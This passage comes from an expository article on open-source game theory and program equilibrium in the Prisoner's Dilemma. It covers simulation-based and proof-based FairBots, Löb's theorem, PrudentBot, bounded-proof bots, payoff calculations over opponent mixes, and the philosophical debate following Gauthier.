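| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 37% |

If a tournament's time limit allows only 20 runs, a grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 will exceed that limit in about 36% of its games against a copy of itself. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. In a 2013 tournament that also had a time limit, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code, according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Oesterheld suggested that a program could recognise another grounded FairBot and draw the length of the chain instead of running each step. This would save time but require some analysis of the opponent's code.

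Simulation also fails if the opponent can detect that it is being simulated. The rules of the game prevent this, because the opponent receives the same text whether its move is real or simulated. On an actual computer, though, a program may be able to check the clock or find out which program started it. An opponent that cooperates in simulations and defects in the real game would earn 3 against the grounded FairBot every time, and the grounded FairBot would earn 0. Tournament organisers who want to allow simulation therefore need to hide such clues.

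Opponents that act randomly cause a different problem, because a single run shows only one of the moves they might make. If the opponent cooperates half the time and ε is 0.05, the grounded FairBot cooperates 52.5% of the time, but its move doesn't depend on the opponent's move in the actual game. In about 26% of games, it cooperates while the opponent defects. The opponent still averages only 1.55, less than it would get by cooperating every time.

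In other games, one run may be too few to discourage cheating. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second player. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money only if that run returns the $4. A second player who returns the $4 with probability *p* expects to earn *p*(6 − 4*p*) dollars. This is $2 for a player who always returns it, but $2.25 for one who returns it three-quarters of the time.

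If the first program instead runs the second one twice and requires a fair result both times, the second player's expected payoff is *p*²(6 − 4*p*). This is highest when *p* is 1, so the second player does best by always returning the money. The extra run is safe because the second player's program can return the money without simulating anybody. If that program also ran its opponent twice, the simulations could multiply as they do with three players.

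## Testing the opponent by proof

A program can also work out its opponent's move by reasoning about the opponent's code instead of running it. For example, CooperateBot's only instruction returns C, so there is a short proof that it cooperates. A program can search for such proofs. This avoids the endless loops that simulation can cause, although the search can take far longer than running the opponent.

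### FairBot and its safety

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a longer version of the paper by LaVictoire and colleagues, studied a FairBot that works this way:

```
def move(opponent):
    if provable(opponent, me, "C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

Here `provable(opponent, me, "C")` is true if there is a proof that the opponent's program returns C when it reads `me`. The proof has to be in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs, and even about what PA itself proves, because one can encode every program and proof as a number.

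This FairBot is an idealisation, because no algorithm can decide for every claim whether a proof exists. But it is easier to analyse than a program that limits its search for proofs, and most of the results also hold for such programs.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since the proof is easy, and defects against DefectBot. It is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, so soundness guarantees that the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does. FairBot therefore never earns 0, and its opponent never earns more than 2.

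The guarantee holds only if the proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system, which proves some claim and its opposite, proves every claim, including the false claim that DefectBot will cooperate, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with DefectBot.

### Löb's theorem

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Mutual cooperation seems possible, but so does mutual defection, where each fails to find a proof because the other does too.

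A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □φ for the claim that PA proves φ, and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that it does. Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ is true", then PA can prove φ. So PA can prove □φ → φ only for claims φ that it can prove anyway. If φ is 0 = 1, for instance, □φ → φ amounts to saying that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove unless it is inconsistent. This is surprising because □φ → φ looks like a harmless statement of trust in PA, and one might expect PA to prove it for every φ.

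Now suppose FairBot 1 meets FairBot 2, which may have a different text. Let A be the claim that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the claim that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves B, so □B → A. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves A, so □A → B. PA can prove both of these facts from the two programs' code.
2. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of A and a proof of B.
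3. By step 1, those two proofs would make both programs cooperate. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. FairBot 1 therefore finds a proof of B, FairBot 2 finds a proof of A, and both cooperate.

Each program needs only a proof about the other's code. That proof exists before either program starts, so neither has to wait for the other to finish its search. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft.

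The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the argument avoids an infinite regress. It uses a self-referential sentence Ψ, here "If PA proves this sentence, then both FairBots cooperate." Suppose PA proves Ψ. PA can then also prove that it proves Ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with Ψ, PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 3 they do. So if PA proves Ψ, both FairBots cooperate. This is the statement Ψ itself, and PA can carry out every step of the reasoning, so PA proves Ψ. Both FairBots therefore cooperate.

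The argument does not require the two programs to have the same text. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard wrote his self-recognising program in BASIC while McAfee described his as a logical formula, so the two would have defected against each other. But FairBots written in those two languages would cooperate. They can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share a core in which the argument works.

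### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates if the opponent passes two tests, and defects otherwise:

- Cooperation test: PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- DefectBot test: PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent. The DefectBot test needs this axiom to handle opponents that search for proofs themselves. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, one has to prove that no such proof exists. Since PA proves that DefectBot defects, it could also prove that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent, which PA+1 can rule out but PA can't.

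The table gives PrudentBot's matches, with its own move and payoff first.

| Opponent | Cooperation test | DefectBot test | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | pass | fail | D, C | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | fail | pass | D, D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | pass | pass | C, C | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | pass | pass | C, C | 2, 2 |

A sound proof system proves only true statements. CooperateBot therefore fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, and DefectBot fails the cooperation test because it always defects.

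As just shown, FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. PA can prove this by checking the PA+1 proof line by line. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot applies the same rule to PrudentBot, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate, as two FairBots do.

When PrudentBot meets itself, the DefectBot test checks whether PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. It does, because DefectBot fails the cooperation test, and PA+1 can prove this. The rest of the argument is the same as before. If the DefectBot test used plain PA instead, neither FairBot nor PrudentBot could pass it, and PrudentBot would defect against both.

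Like FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates, so no opponent can exploit it. Two PrudentBots therefore form a program equilibrium.

To cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, a program that chooses its move by proof has to examine how its opponent plays against another program. Barasz and colleagues considered programs whose move depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with it, so the program can't distinguish the two opponents and cooperates with both.

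Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot by comparing it to a cold virus. A person with a cold would rather stay at home and not infect anyone. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but this is very unlikely. On paper, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot and staying at home counts as defecting, yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for staying mild. Oesterheld objected, as described earlier, that other programs may reward those that cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues would not expect such contrived programs to arise naturally, so the disagreement is largely about which opponents are likely.

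### Obstacles to a single best program

No program is best against every opponent, because a spoiler can be written to recognize that program's text and treat it worse than others. Barasz and colleagues examined whether a best program exists among modal agents, which respond to an opponent's behavior rather than its text. A modal agent's move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's moves, either against it or against simpler modal agents. FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all modal agents.

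If two modal agents ever make different moves against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. A program can therefore score lower because of how it treats a third program. For example, TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot, which defect against DefectBot, each earn 1.

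Another obstacle is that a program can be safe against modal agents but not against other programs. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with a particular FairBot. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot against every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But if a program cooperates only with that FairBot's exact text, JustBot will cooperate with it, and the program will defect and earn 3.

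A given modal agent also can't predict some opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of slower FairBots, called WaitFairBot 1, WaitFairBot 2 and so on. Each version searches for proofs in a stronger system than the one before, and proving that it will cooperate requires assuming that this system is consistent. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot, then beyond some point in the series it never achieves mutual cooperation with a WaitFairBot. This applies to PrudentBot, and would still apply if PrudentBot's DefectBot test used a much stronger system than PA+1.

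Barasz and colleagues did not rule out that one modal agent is best in some weaker sense. They suggested that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet.

### Limiting the length of proofs

A real program can search for proofs only up to some limit. DupocBot, whose name stands for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", is a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. It is unexploitable for any *k*, because a short proof is as reliable as a long one. If *k* is too small, DupocBot misses chances to cooperate. For example, the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than ten characters, so DupocBot can't find it with a limit of ten.

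Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to need a proof that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on, which looks as if it could never fit into *k* characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do, around 95% predicted that its search would run out and it would defect.

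They were wrong. Andrew Critch had proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let *p*[*k*] be a claim about a number *k*, and write □ₖ for "has a proof of at most *k* characters". Subject to some conditions on how efficiently the proof system works, a simple form of the theorem is:

If ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₁, □ₖ *p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*]), then ⊢ (for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*[*k*]) for some number *k*₂.

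For DupocBot, *p*[*k*] is the claim that DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its own copy. A proof of this claim within the limit would make it true, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then gives one proof that covers every *k* above *k*₂. Applying this proof to a particular *k* lengthens it by little more than the digits of *k*, so the resulting proof fits within *k* characters once *k* is large enough. Both DupocBots find that proof and cooperate.

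Searching through all texts in alphabetical order is impractical because the time it takes grows exponentially with *k*. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. However, the result doesn't depend on the order of the search, and Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they will finish in a fraction of a second. Against less familiar opponents, DupocBot would need better methods for finding proofs, and it would not cooperate with opponents whose code is too tangled to analyse.

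### DupocBot against its mirror image

CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") looks for a proof of at most *k* characters that the opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It never exploits anyone, since it defects only against opponents that defect. But other programs can exploit it, and when *k* is 10 it cooperates even with DefectBot.

Two CupodBots with a large *k* defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. A short proof that both will defect would make them defect, so the bounded theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The two CupodBots earn 1 each, compared with 2 each for two DupocBots.

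Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The natural argument is that swapping C and D turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. This argument is incomplete because swapping the letters in the two programs doesn't swap them inside the proof system, which might make one claim easier to prove than its mirror image.

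*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes the gap with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. The system adds two symbols to PA, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length.

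DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. These claims are symmetric, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected. DupocBot is unexploitable, so this can't happen and both searches must fail. DupocBot therefore defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0.

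This holds for every *k*, as long as both programs have the same limit. Both claims are true, but neither has a proof within the limit. The result is for this proof system and may not hold in one that treats the moves differently.

### Checking the proofs by machine

Such arguments are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues found an error in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had labelled easy, about a program called DIMCID. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but with a large enough limit it defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. The prediction that DIMCID defects is therefore self-fulfilling, since proving it would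 make DIMCID defect.

Duclaux and colleagues guarded against such errors by writing their proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, but this doesn't affect the proofs' reliability, since the kernel checks them regardless of author. Readers still have to judge whether the ten definitions underlying the proofs describe the intended game.

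About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs in a reasonable number of steps. Critch and colleagues had assumed this in order to use the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

The researchers considered all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program with itself, and determined the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

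One of the nine is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot, because DupocBot's code is different and no proof can show that it is CupodBot's. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it proves, within *k* characters, that CupodTrollBot's own search for a proof, also limited to *k* characters, will fail.

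Proving that a search for a proof fails can require a longer proof than the search allows. For example, a program might search, up to a length limit, for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proof's conclusion false. So it defects, but no proof within the limit shows that it will.

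In CupodTrollBot's case, a proof that the search fails would also show that the proof system has no contradiction of up to about *k* characters, since a contradiction would let it prove anything. Logicians know that this kind of limited consistency can be proved for every length *n* and that the proof can't be extremely short, but they don't know whether it can be as short as about *n* characters. Both programs cooperate if DupocBot can find a short enough proof. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and earns 3.

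The same question matters for PrudentBot, because its DefectBot test also requires a proof that a search fails. When proof length is unlimited, PrudentBot avoids the problem by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues defined a limited PrudentBot that has *k* characters for each test and no stronger proof system. If the short proofs exist, this PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. If they don't, it defects against both, and each player earns 1. PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot is therefore well established only for the version with unlimited proofs.

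### Do different designs cooperate?

Programs can cooperate even if their authors chose different ways of testing the opponent. Oesterheld showed that any two of the following programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium: the proof-based FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, which comes from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The result holds provided that the grounded FairBot's ε is above zero and at most 1/2, the limit derived earlier.

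Suppose the proof-based FairBot plays the grounded FairBot, which either cooperates straight away or copies its opponent. Let G be the claim that the grounded FairBot cooperates.

1. If PA proves G, the proof-based FairBot cooperates, because that is its rule.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates straight away or copies a C.
3. PA can prove both of these facts, so it proves □G → G. By Löb's theorem, it proves G.

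The proof-based FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the grounded FairBot copies its move. CIMCIC's task is even easier, because step 2, with CIMCIC in place of the proof-based FairBot, is already the claim it needs to prove.

The original PrudentBot would defect against the grounded FairBot, which fails the DefectBot test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changed the test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − ε, so the two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε (0.95 when ε = 0.05). With a higher θ, PrudentBot would defect.

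These results cover idealised programs with unlimited proofs. Critch and colleagues proved that DupocBot and CIMCIC also cooperate when both have the same large limit, but the question about short proofs is still open for the limited PrudentBot. Speed could be another obstacle, because a grounded FairBot that runs DupocBot must wait for DupocBot's entire proof search to finish.

CliqueBot defects against all four designs because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. The proof-based programs therefore can't find a proof that it cooperates, and they defect too. Unless it cooperates straight away, the grounded FairBot copies CliqueBot's defection. Better tests of behavior wouldn't help these programs, because CliqueBot responds only to text. Barasz and colleagues used the same fact to show that CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself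 but not with a rewritten version that behaves identically, whereas a modal agent treats such programs alike.

### Checking for identical code first

An author could try to combine the two approaches by comparing texts first and testing behavior only if they differ:

```
def move(opponent):
    if opponent == me:
        return "C"
    if provable(opponent, me, "C"):
        return "C"
    return "D"
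```

This program is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an exact copy, which also cooperates, or with an opponent that provably cooperates. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium. If the opponent's text differs, the program follows FairBot's rule, so it cooperates with FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and differently written versions of itself.

With unlimited proofs, comparing texts does not raise the program's payoffs against these opponents, because FairBot already cooperates with its own copies. The comparison helps when proofs are limited, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem guarantees cooperation only for a large enough *k*, whereas programs with identical texts cooperate for any *k*, without a search.

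Adding the comparison helps the limited PrudentBot more, because without it the bot may defect against its own copy. With it, exact copies cooperate regardless of the answer to the open question about short proofs. Whether two differently written versions cooperate would still depend on that answer.

The comparison also saves a grounded FairBot time, because two identical copies would cooperate immediately instead of starting chains of simulations. ε must still be above zero for games between copiers with different texts.

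However, existing CliqueBots defect against the combined program because its text differs from theirs. Its search for a proof that they cooperate therefore fails, so it defects too, and both players earn 1. An author who expects to meet many copies of a particular CliqueBot can earn 2 against them only by submitting exactly that text, which rules out cooperation with every other design.

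## Expected payoff as a function of the opponent mix

The best program to submit depends on which opponents are common, even though a program can read each opponent before it moves. This is because opponents read the program too, and some respond to how it treats others. If an author adds an instruction to defect against CooperateBot, the program earns an extra point from every CooperateBot but loses the cooperation of any opponent that checks for this. Joining a group of CliqueBots likewise means giving up cooperation with everybody else.

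The author has to choose all of a program's responses before the match, so the program commits the author to them. The mix of opponents determines how often each response matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that transparent players may do better with such commitments than by always following the intentions they form at the time.

### Payoffs for five programs

A large population contains CooperateBots, DefectBots, CliqueBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, with shares *c*, *d*, *k*, *f* and *p*. (In this section *k* is a share, not a limit on proof length.) All the CliqueBots have the same text, and the FairBots and PrudentBots can search for proofs of any length. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

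| | CooperateBot (*c*) | DefectBot (*d*) | CliqueBot (*k*) | FairBot (*f*) | PrudentBot (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | R | S | S | R | S |
| DefectBot | T | P | P | P | P |
| CliqueBot | T | P | R | P | P |
| FairBot | R | P | P | R | R |
| PrudentBot | T | P | P | R | R |

Averaging each row over the mix gives the following expected payoffs. The last column shows them for a mix of 20% CooperateBots, 20% DefectBots, 10% CliqueBots, 30% FairBots and 20% PrudentBots.

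| Program | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | R(*c* + *f*) + S(*d* + *k* + *p*) | 1.0 |
| DefectBot | T*c* + P(1 − *c*) | 1.4 |
| CliqueBot | T*c* + R*k* + P(*d* + *f* + *p*) | 1.5 |
| FairBot | R(*c* + *f* + *p*) + P(*d* + *k*) | 1.7 |
| PrudentBot | T*c* + R(*f* + *p*) + P(*d* + *k*) | 1.9 |

PrudentBot, for instance, earns 3 from the 20% of opponents that are CooperateBots, 2 from the 50% that are FairBots or PrudentBots, and 1 from the other 30%. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.9.

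### Where the ranking changes

Some of these programs never fall behind others. PrudentBot earns *c*(T − R) more than FairBot, because they differ only in how they treat CooperateBot. CliqueBot earns *k*(R − P) more than DefectBot, because they differ only in how they treat CliqueBot. FairBot earns at least as much as CooperateBot against every opponent in the table. None of these leads can be negative, so an author who can submit any of the five only has to compare PrudentBot with CliqueBot. The difference between them is

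R(*f* + *p*) + P*k* − R*k* − P(*f* + *p*) = (R − P)(*f* + *p* − *k*)

PrudentBot therefore earns more than CliqueBot when *f* + *p* exceeds *k*, that is, when FairBots and PrudentBots together outnumber CliqueBots. In the example, FairBots and PrudentBots make up 50% of opponents and CliqueBots make up 10%, so PrudentBot earns 0.4 more. The shares of CooperateBots and DefectBots don't affect this comparison, because PrudentBot and CliqueBot defect against both.

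If the CliqueBots have several texts, a program can match only one of them. Suppose 60% of opponents are CliqueBots, split evenly between three texts, and 25% are FairBots or PrudentBots. Any one CliqueBot cooperates with only 20% of opponents, while PrudentBot cooperates with 25% and so earns more.

An author who is unsure about the mix can use the average of the shares they consider possible, because each payoff is a sum of shares multiplied by fixed amounts. Suppose there is an even chance that *k* is 0.6 and *f* + *p* is 0.2, or that *k* is 0 and *f* + *p* is 0.5. The average of *k* is 0.3 and the average of *f* + *p* is 0.35, so PrudentBot's expected payoff is 0.05 higher than CliqueBot's, although it would be 0.4 lower in the first case.

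PrudentBot may not be available in practice, since no one yet knows whether the version with limited proofs cooperates with copies of itself. The next table compares the other programs.

| Comparison | General condition | With the payoffs used here |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot beats DefectBot | (*f* + *p*)(R − P) > *c*(T − R) | *f* + *p* > *c* |
| FairBot beats CliqueBot | (*f* + *p* − *k*)(R − P) > *c*(T − R) | *f* + *p* > *c* + *k* |
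| CooperateBot beats DefectBot | *f*(R − P) > *c*(T − R) + (*d* + *k* + *p*)(P − S) | *f* > 1/2 |

FairBot can earn less than DefectBot when CooperateBots are common. If half of all opponents are CooperateBots, 40% are FairBots or PrudentBots and 10% are DefectBots, FairBot earns 1.9 on average and DefectBot earns 2.0. CooperateBot earns 1 more than DefectBot against FairBots and 1 less against everything else, so it earns more on average only if more than half of all opponents are FairBots.

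### When exploiting CooperateBot backfires

PrudentBot's lead over FairBot disappears if enough opponents defect against programs that exploit CooperateBot. The organiser of the 2013 tournament gave contestants a sample entry that runs its opponent's program against CooperateBot and cooperates only if that program cooperates. FairBot earns R against this entry because it cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot, so it and the sample entry defect against each other and it earns P.

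Let *j* be the share of such programs. FairBot's lead over PrudentBot is now

*j*(R − P) − *c*(T − R)

With the payoffs used here, FairBot earns more whenever *j* exceeds *c*. To see the effect on all five programs, suppose the sample program makes up 30% of opponents and the earlier mix the other 70%.

| Program | Earlier mix | With 30% sample programs |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1.0 | 1.30 |
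| DefectBot | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| CliqueBot | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| FairBot | 1.7 | 1.79 |
| PrudentBot | 1.9 | 1.63 |

FairBot now has the highest expected payoff, and even CooperateBot overtakes DefectBot. If the sample program reduces the shares of the other kinds proportionally, as it does here, FairBot overtakes PrudentBot once *j* is above one-sixth.

This condition quantifies the disagreement between Oesterheld, who warned that other programs may reward cooperation with CooperateBot, and Barasz and colleagues, who considered such programs contrived. Each extra CooperateBot offsets the effect of one program that protects CooperateBots. The sample entry shows that people write such protective programs, but it doesn't show that they are common.

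So no program is best against every mix. CliqueBot, PrudentBot and FairBot each have the highest expected payoff in some mix of the programs described so far, and any other program would do badly in a population of mostly spoilers against it.

### Reading errors

So far, programs have read each other without error. Now suppose a population contains only conditional cooperators, with share *r*, and DefectBots. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability *m*, in which case both cooperate. Otherwise both defect. With probability *e*, a conditional cooperator mistakes a DefectBot for a conditional cooperator and cooperates with it. The expected payoffs are

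Conditional cooperator: P + *rm*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*e*(P − S)

DefectBot: P + *re*(T − P)

A conditional cooperator gains R − P whenever it recognises another and loses P − S whenever a DefectBot fools it. A DefectBot gains T − P whenever it fools a conditional cooperator. Rearranging shows that conditional cooperators earn more than DefectBots when

*m*/*e* > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − *r*)/*r*)(P − S)/(R − P)

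With the payoffs used here, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r* = 1 + 1/*r*. The last column of the table shows the highest error rate that conditional cooperators could tolerate if they recognised each other 90% of the time.

| Share of conditional cooperators | *m*/*e* must exceed | *e* must be below, if *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.43 |

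Conditional cooperators have to read their opponents' code much more accurately when they are rare, because they then have few partners and many chances to lose payoff by mistakenly cooperating with a DefectBot. Even when they are common, they have to recognise each other more than twice as often as they mistake a DefectBot for a conditional cooperator.

A FairBot that uses a sound proof system never cooperates with a DefectBot, so *e* is 0. This FairBot earns more than DefectBot as long as it sometimes recognises other conditional cooperators in the population. For the grounded FairBot, *m* is 1 and *e* is ε, the probability of cooperating straight away. With ε = 0.05, grounded FairBots earn more than DefectBots once they make up about 5.3% of the population. When they make up nearly all of it, they earn more only if ε is below 1/2, which is consistent with the limit derived earlier for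 a program equilibrium.

### Gauthier's condition

The condition on *m*/*e* goes back to *Morals by Agreement*, a 1986 book by the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier asked whether it is rational to keep an agreement when breaking it would give a higher payoff. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever serves them best at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate too. In the model above, DefectBots correspond to straightforward maximisers and conditional cooperators to constrained maximisers.

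Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, sets out the argument's assumptions. People must be able to change how they make decisions, and they must be at least "translucent", meaning that others have a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of decision-maker they are. A constrained maximiser is then more likely than other people to be taken for one, and so gets more chances to cooperate.

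One objection to applying the argument to people is that someone who intends to cooperate may change their mind when the time comes. The other player may therefore have no reason to expect cooperation from someone who would gain by defecting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is less of a problem in the program game, because players can't intervene after submitting their programs.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining what values the recognition probabilities can take. The model above leaves out one kind of accident, in which one conditional cooperator recognises another but the other fails to recognise it. To include this, suppose each recognises the other independently with probability *a*. Since cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, each then expects 1 − *a* + 2*a*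 = 1 + *a* from the match. Comparing the total payoffs gives the same condition as before, with *a* in place of *m*:

*a*/*e* > 1 + 1/*r*

This version also covers programs that can't read their opponents' code. Such a program cooperates equally often with conditional cooperators and DefectBots, so *a*/*e* is 1 and the condition fails for every *r*. This matches the earlier result that defection is always better when players choose without seeing each other's code.

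In practice, *m* and *e* are probably linked, because a program that requires stronger evidence before cooperating will make fewer mistakes but also miss more partners. Suppose a strict design has *m* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, a ratio *m*/*e* of 25, while a lenient one has *m* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.2, a ratio of 4.75. If conditional cooperators make up only 10% of the population, they need a ratio above 11 to earn more than DefectBots, so the strict design would earn more and the lenient one less. At 50%, both designs would earn more than DefectBots.

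Franssen nevertheless concluded that the argument fails to show that constrained maximisation is a rational strategic choice. The argument arguably applies only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This criticism matters less for an author submitting one program to an existing population, since *r* is then fixed. It matters more when many authors choose at the same time, because each author's best choice depends on an *r* that the others are still determining.

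### Whether to exploit unconditional cooperators

Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with people who would cooperate whatever it did, just as FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson asked whether this was a mistake. He wrote players as Prolog programs that could recognise each other's strategies, and tested them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

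Danielson proposed a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with players who would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares it with a conditional cooperator, using two merchants as an example. The conditionally cooperative merchant always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocally cooperative one does so only if the buyer bargains.

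According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's approximate versions of the reciprocal cooperator and the conditional cooperator did equally well against themselves, each other and DefectBot. Against CooperateBot, the reciprocal cooperator earned T and the conditional cooperator R. PrudentBot and FairBot differ in the same way, so the reciprocal cooperator's advantage is again *c*(T − R).

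Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied, as Philipps recounts, that conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, who in turn support the straightforward maximisers that prey on them. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the maximisers. Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes.

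The payoff formulas support part of Danielson's reply. In the population of five programs, DefectBot earns *c*(T − P) more than P, and all of that excess comes from CooperateBots. FairBots help CooperateBots, which earn R from them but only S from PrudentBots. However, protecting CooperateBots isn't necessary for cooperation among the others, since FairBots and PrudentBots cooperate with each other whether or not CooperateBots are present.

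Philipps objected to the argument on moral grounds, because applied to human society it would mean getting rid of careless people to reduce the income of those who profit from them. He also doubted that reciprocal cooperation was more rational, because two reciprocal cooperators might not be able to cooperate with each other.

To explain the problem, Philipps sorted rules into levels. A level-zero rule is a single move, C or D. A level-one rule gives a response to each move, so there are four of them, including Gauthier's rule of answering C with C and D with D. A level-two rule gives a response to each of the four level-one rules, so there are 16 at level two, and 65,536 at level three.

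Danielson's rule, which is at level two, is to cooperate with players who follow Gauthier's rule and defect against those who follow any of the other three. But when two players follow Danielson's rule, each faces a level-two opponent, for which the rule doesn't specify a response. Neither can safely cooperate first, because the other would exploit an unconditional cooperator.

Programs can get around this. Danielson built an approximation that cooperates with itself, and PrudentBot can be shown to do the same using Löb's theorem. Philipps suggested that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule doesn't settle what to do. A programmer could implement this default for identical programs by adding the text comparison described earlier.

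Gauthier thought the reciprocal cooperator too harsh, but Koons thought it too tolerant. His argument is about how people share the gains from cooperation. Fair players accept only a fair share or better, tolerant players accept any share that leaves them better off, and greedy players demand an unfairly large share. In one of his three-player examples, a player with two fair partners gets 5 whether it is fair or tolerant. If one partner is greedy instead, a tolerant player gets 3 and a fair player gets 2.

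Being tolerant never lowers a player's payoff in this example and sometimes raises it. Tolerant people benefit when fair people discourage greed by refusing to deal with the greedy, but they don't give up any deals themselves. Koons therefore proposed a stricter rule, under which fair people also refuse to deal with tolerant people, with anyone who deals with tolerant people, and so on. If both partners follow this rule, a tolerant player gets 0 instead of 5.

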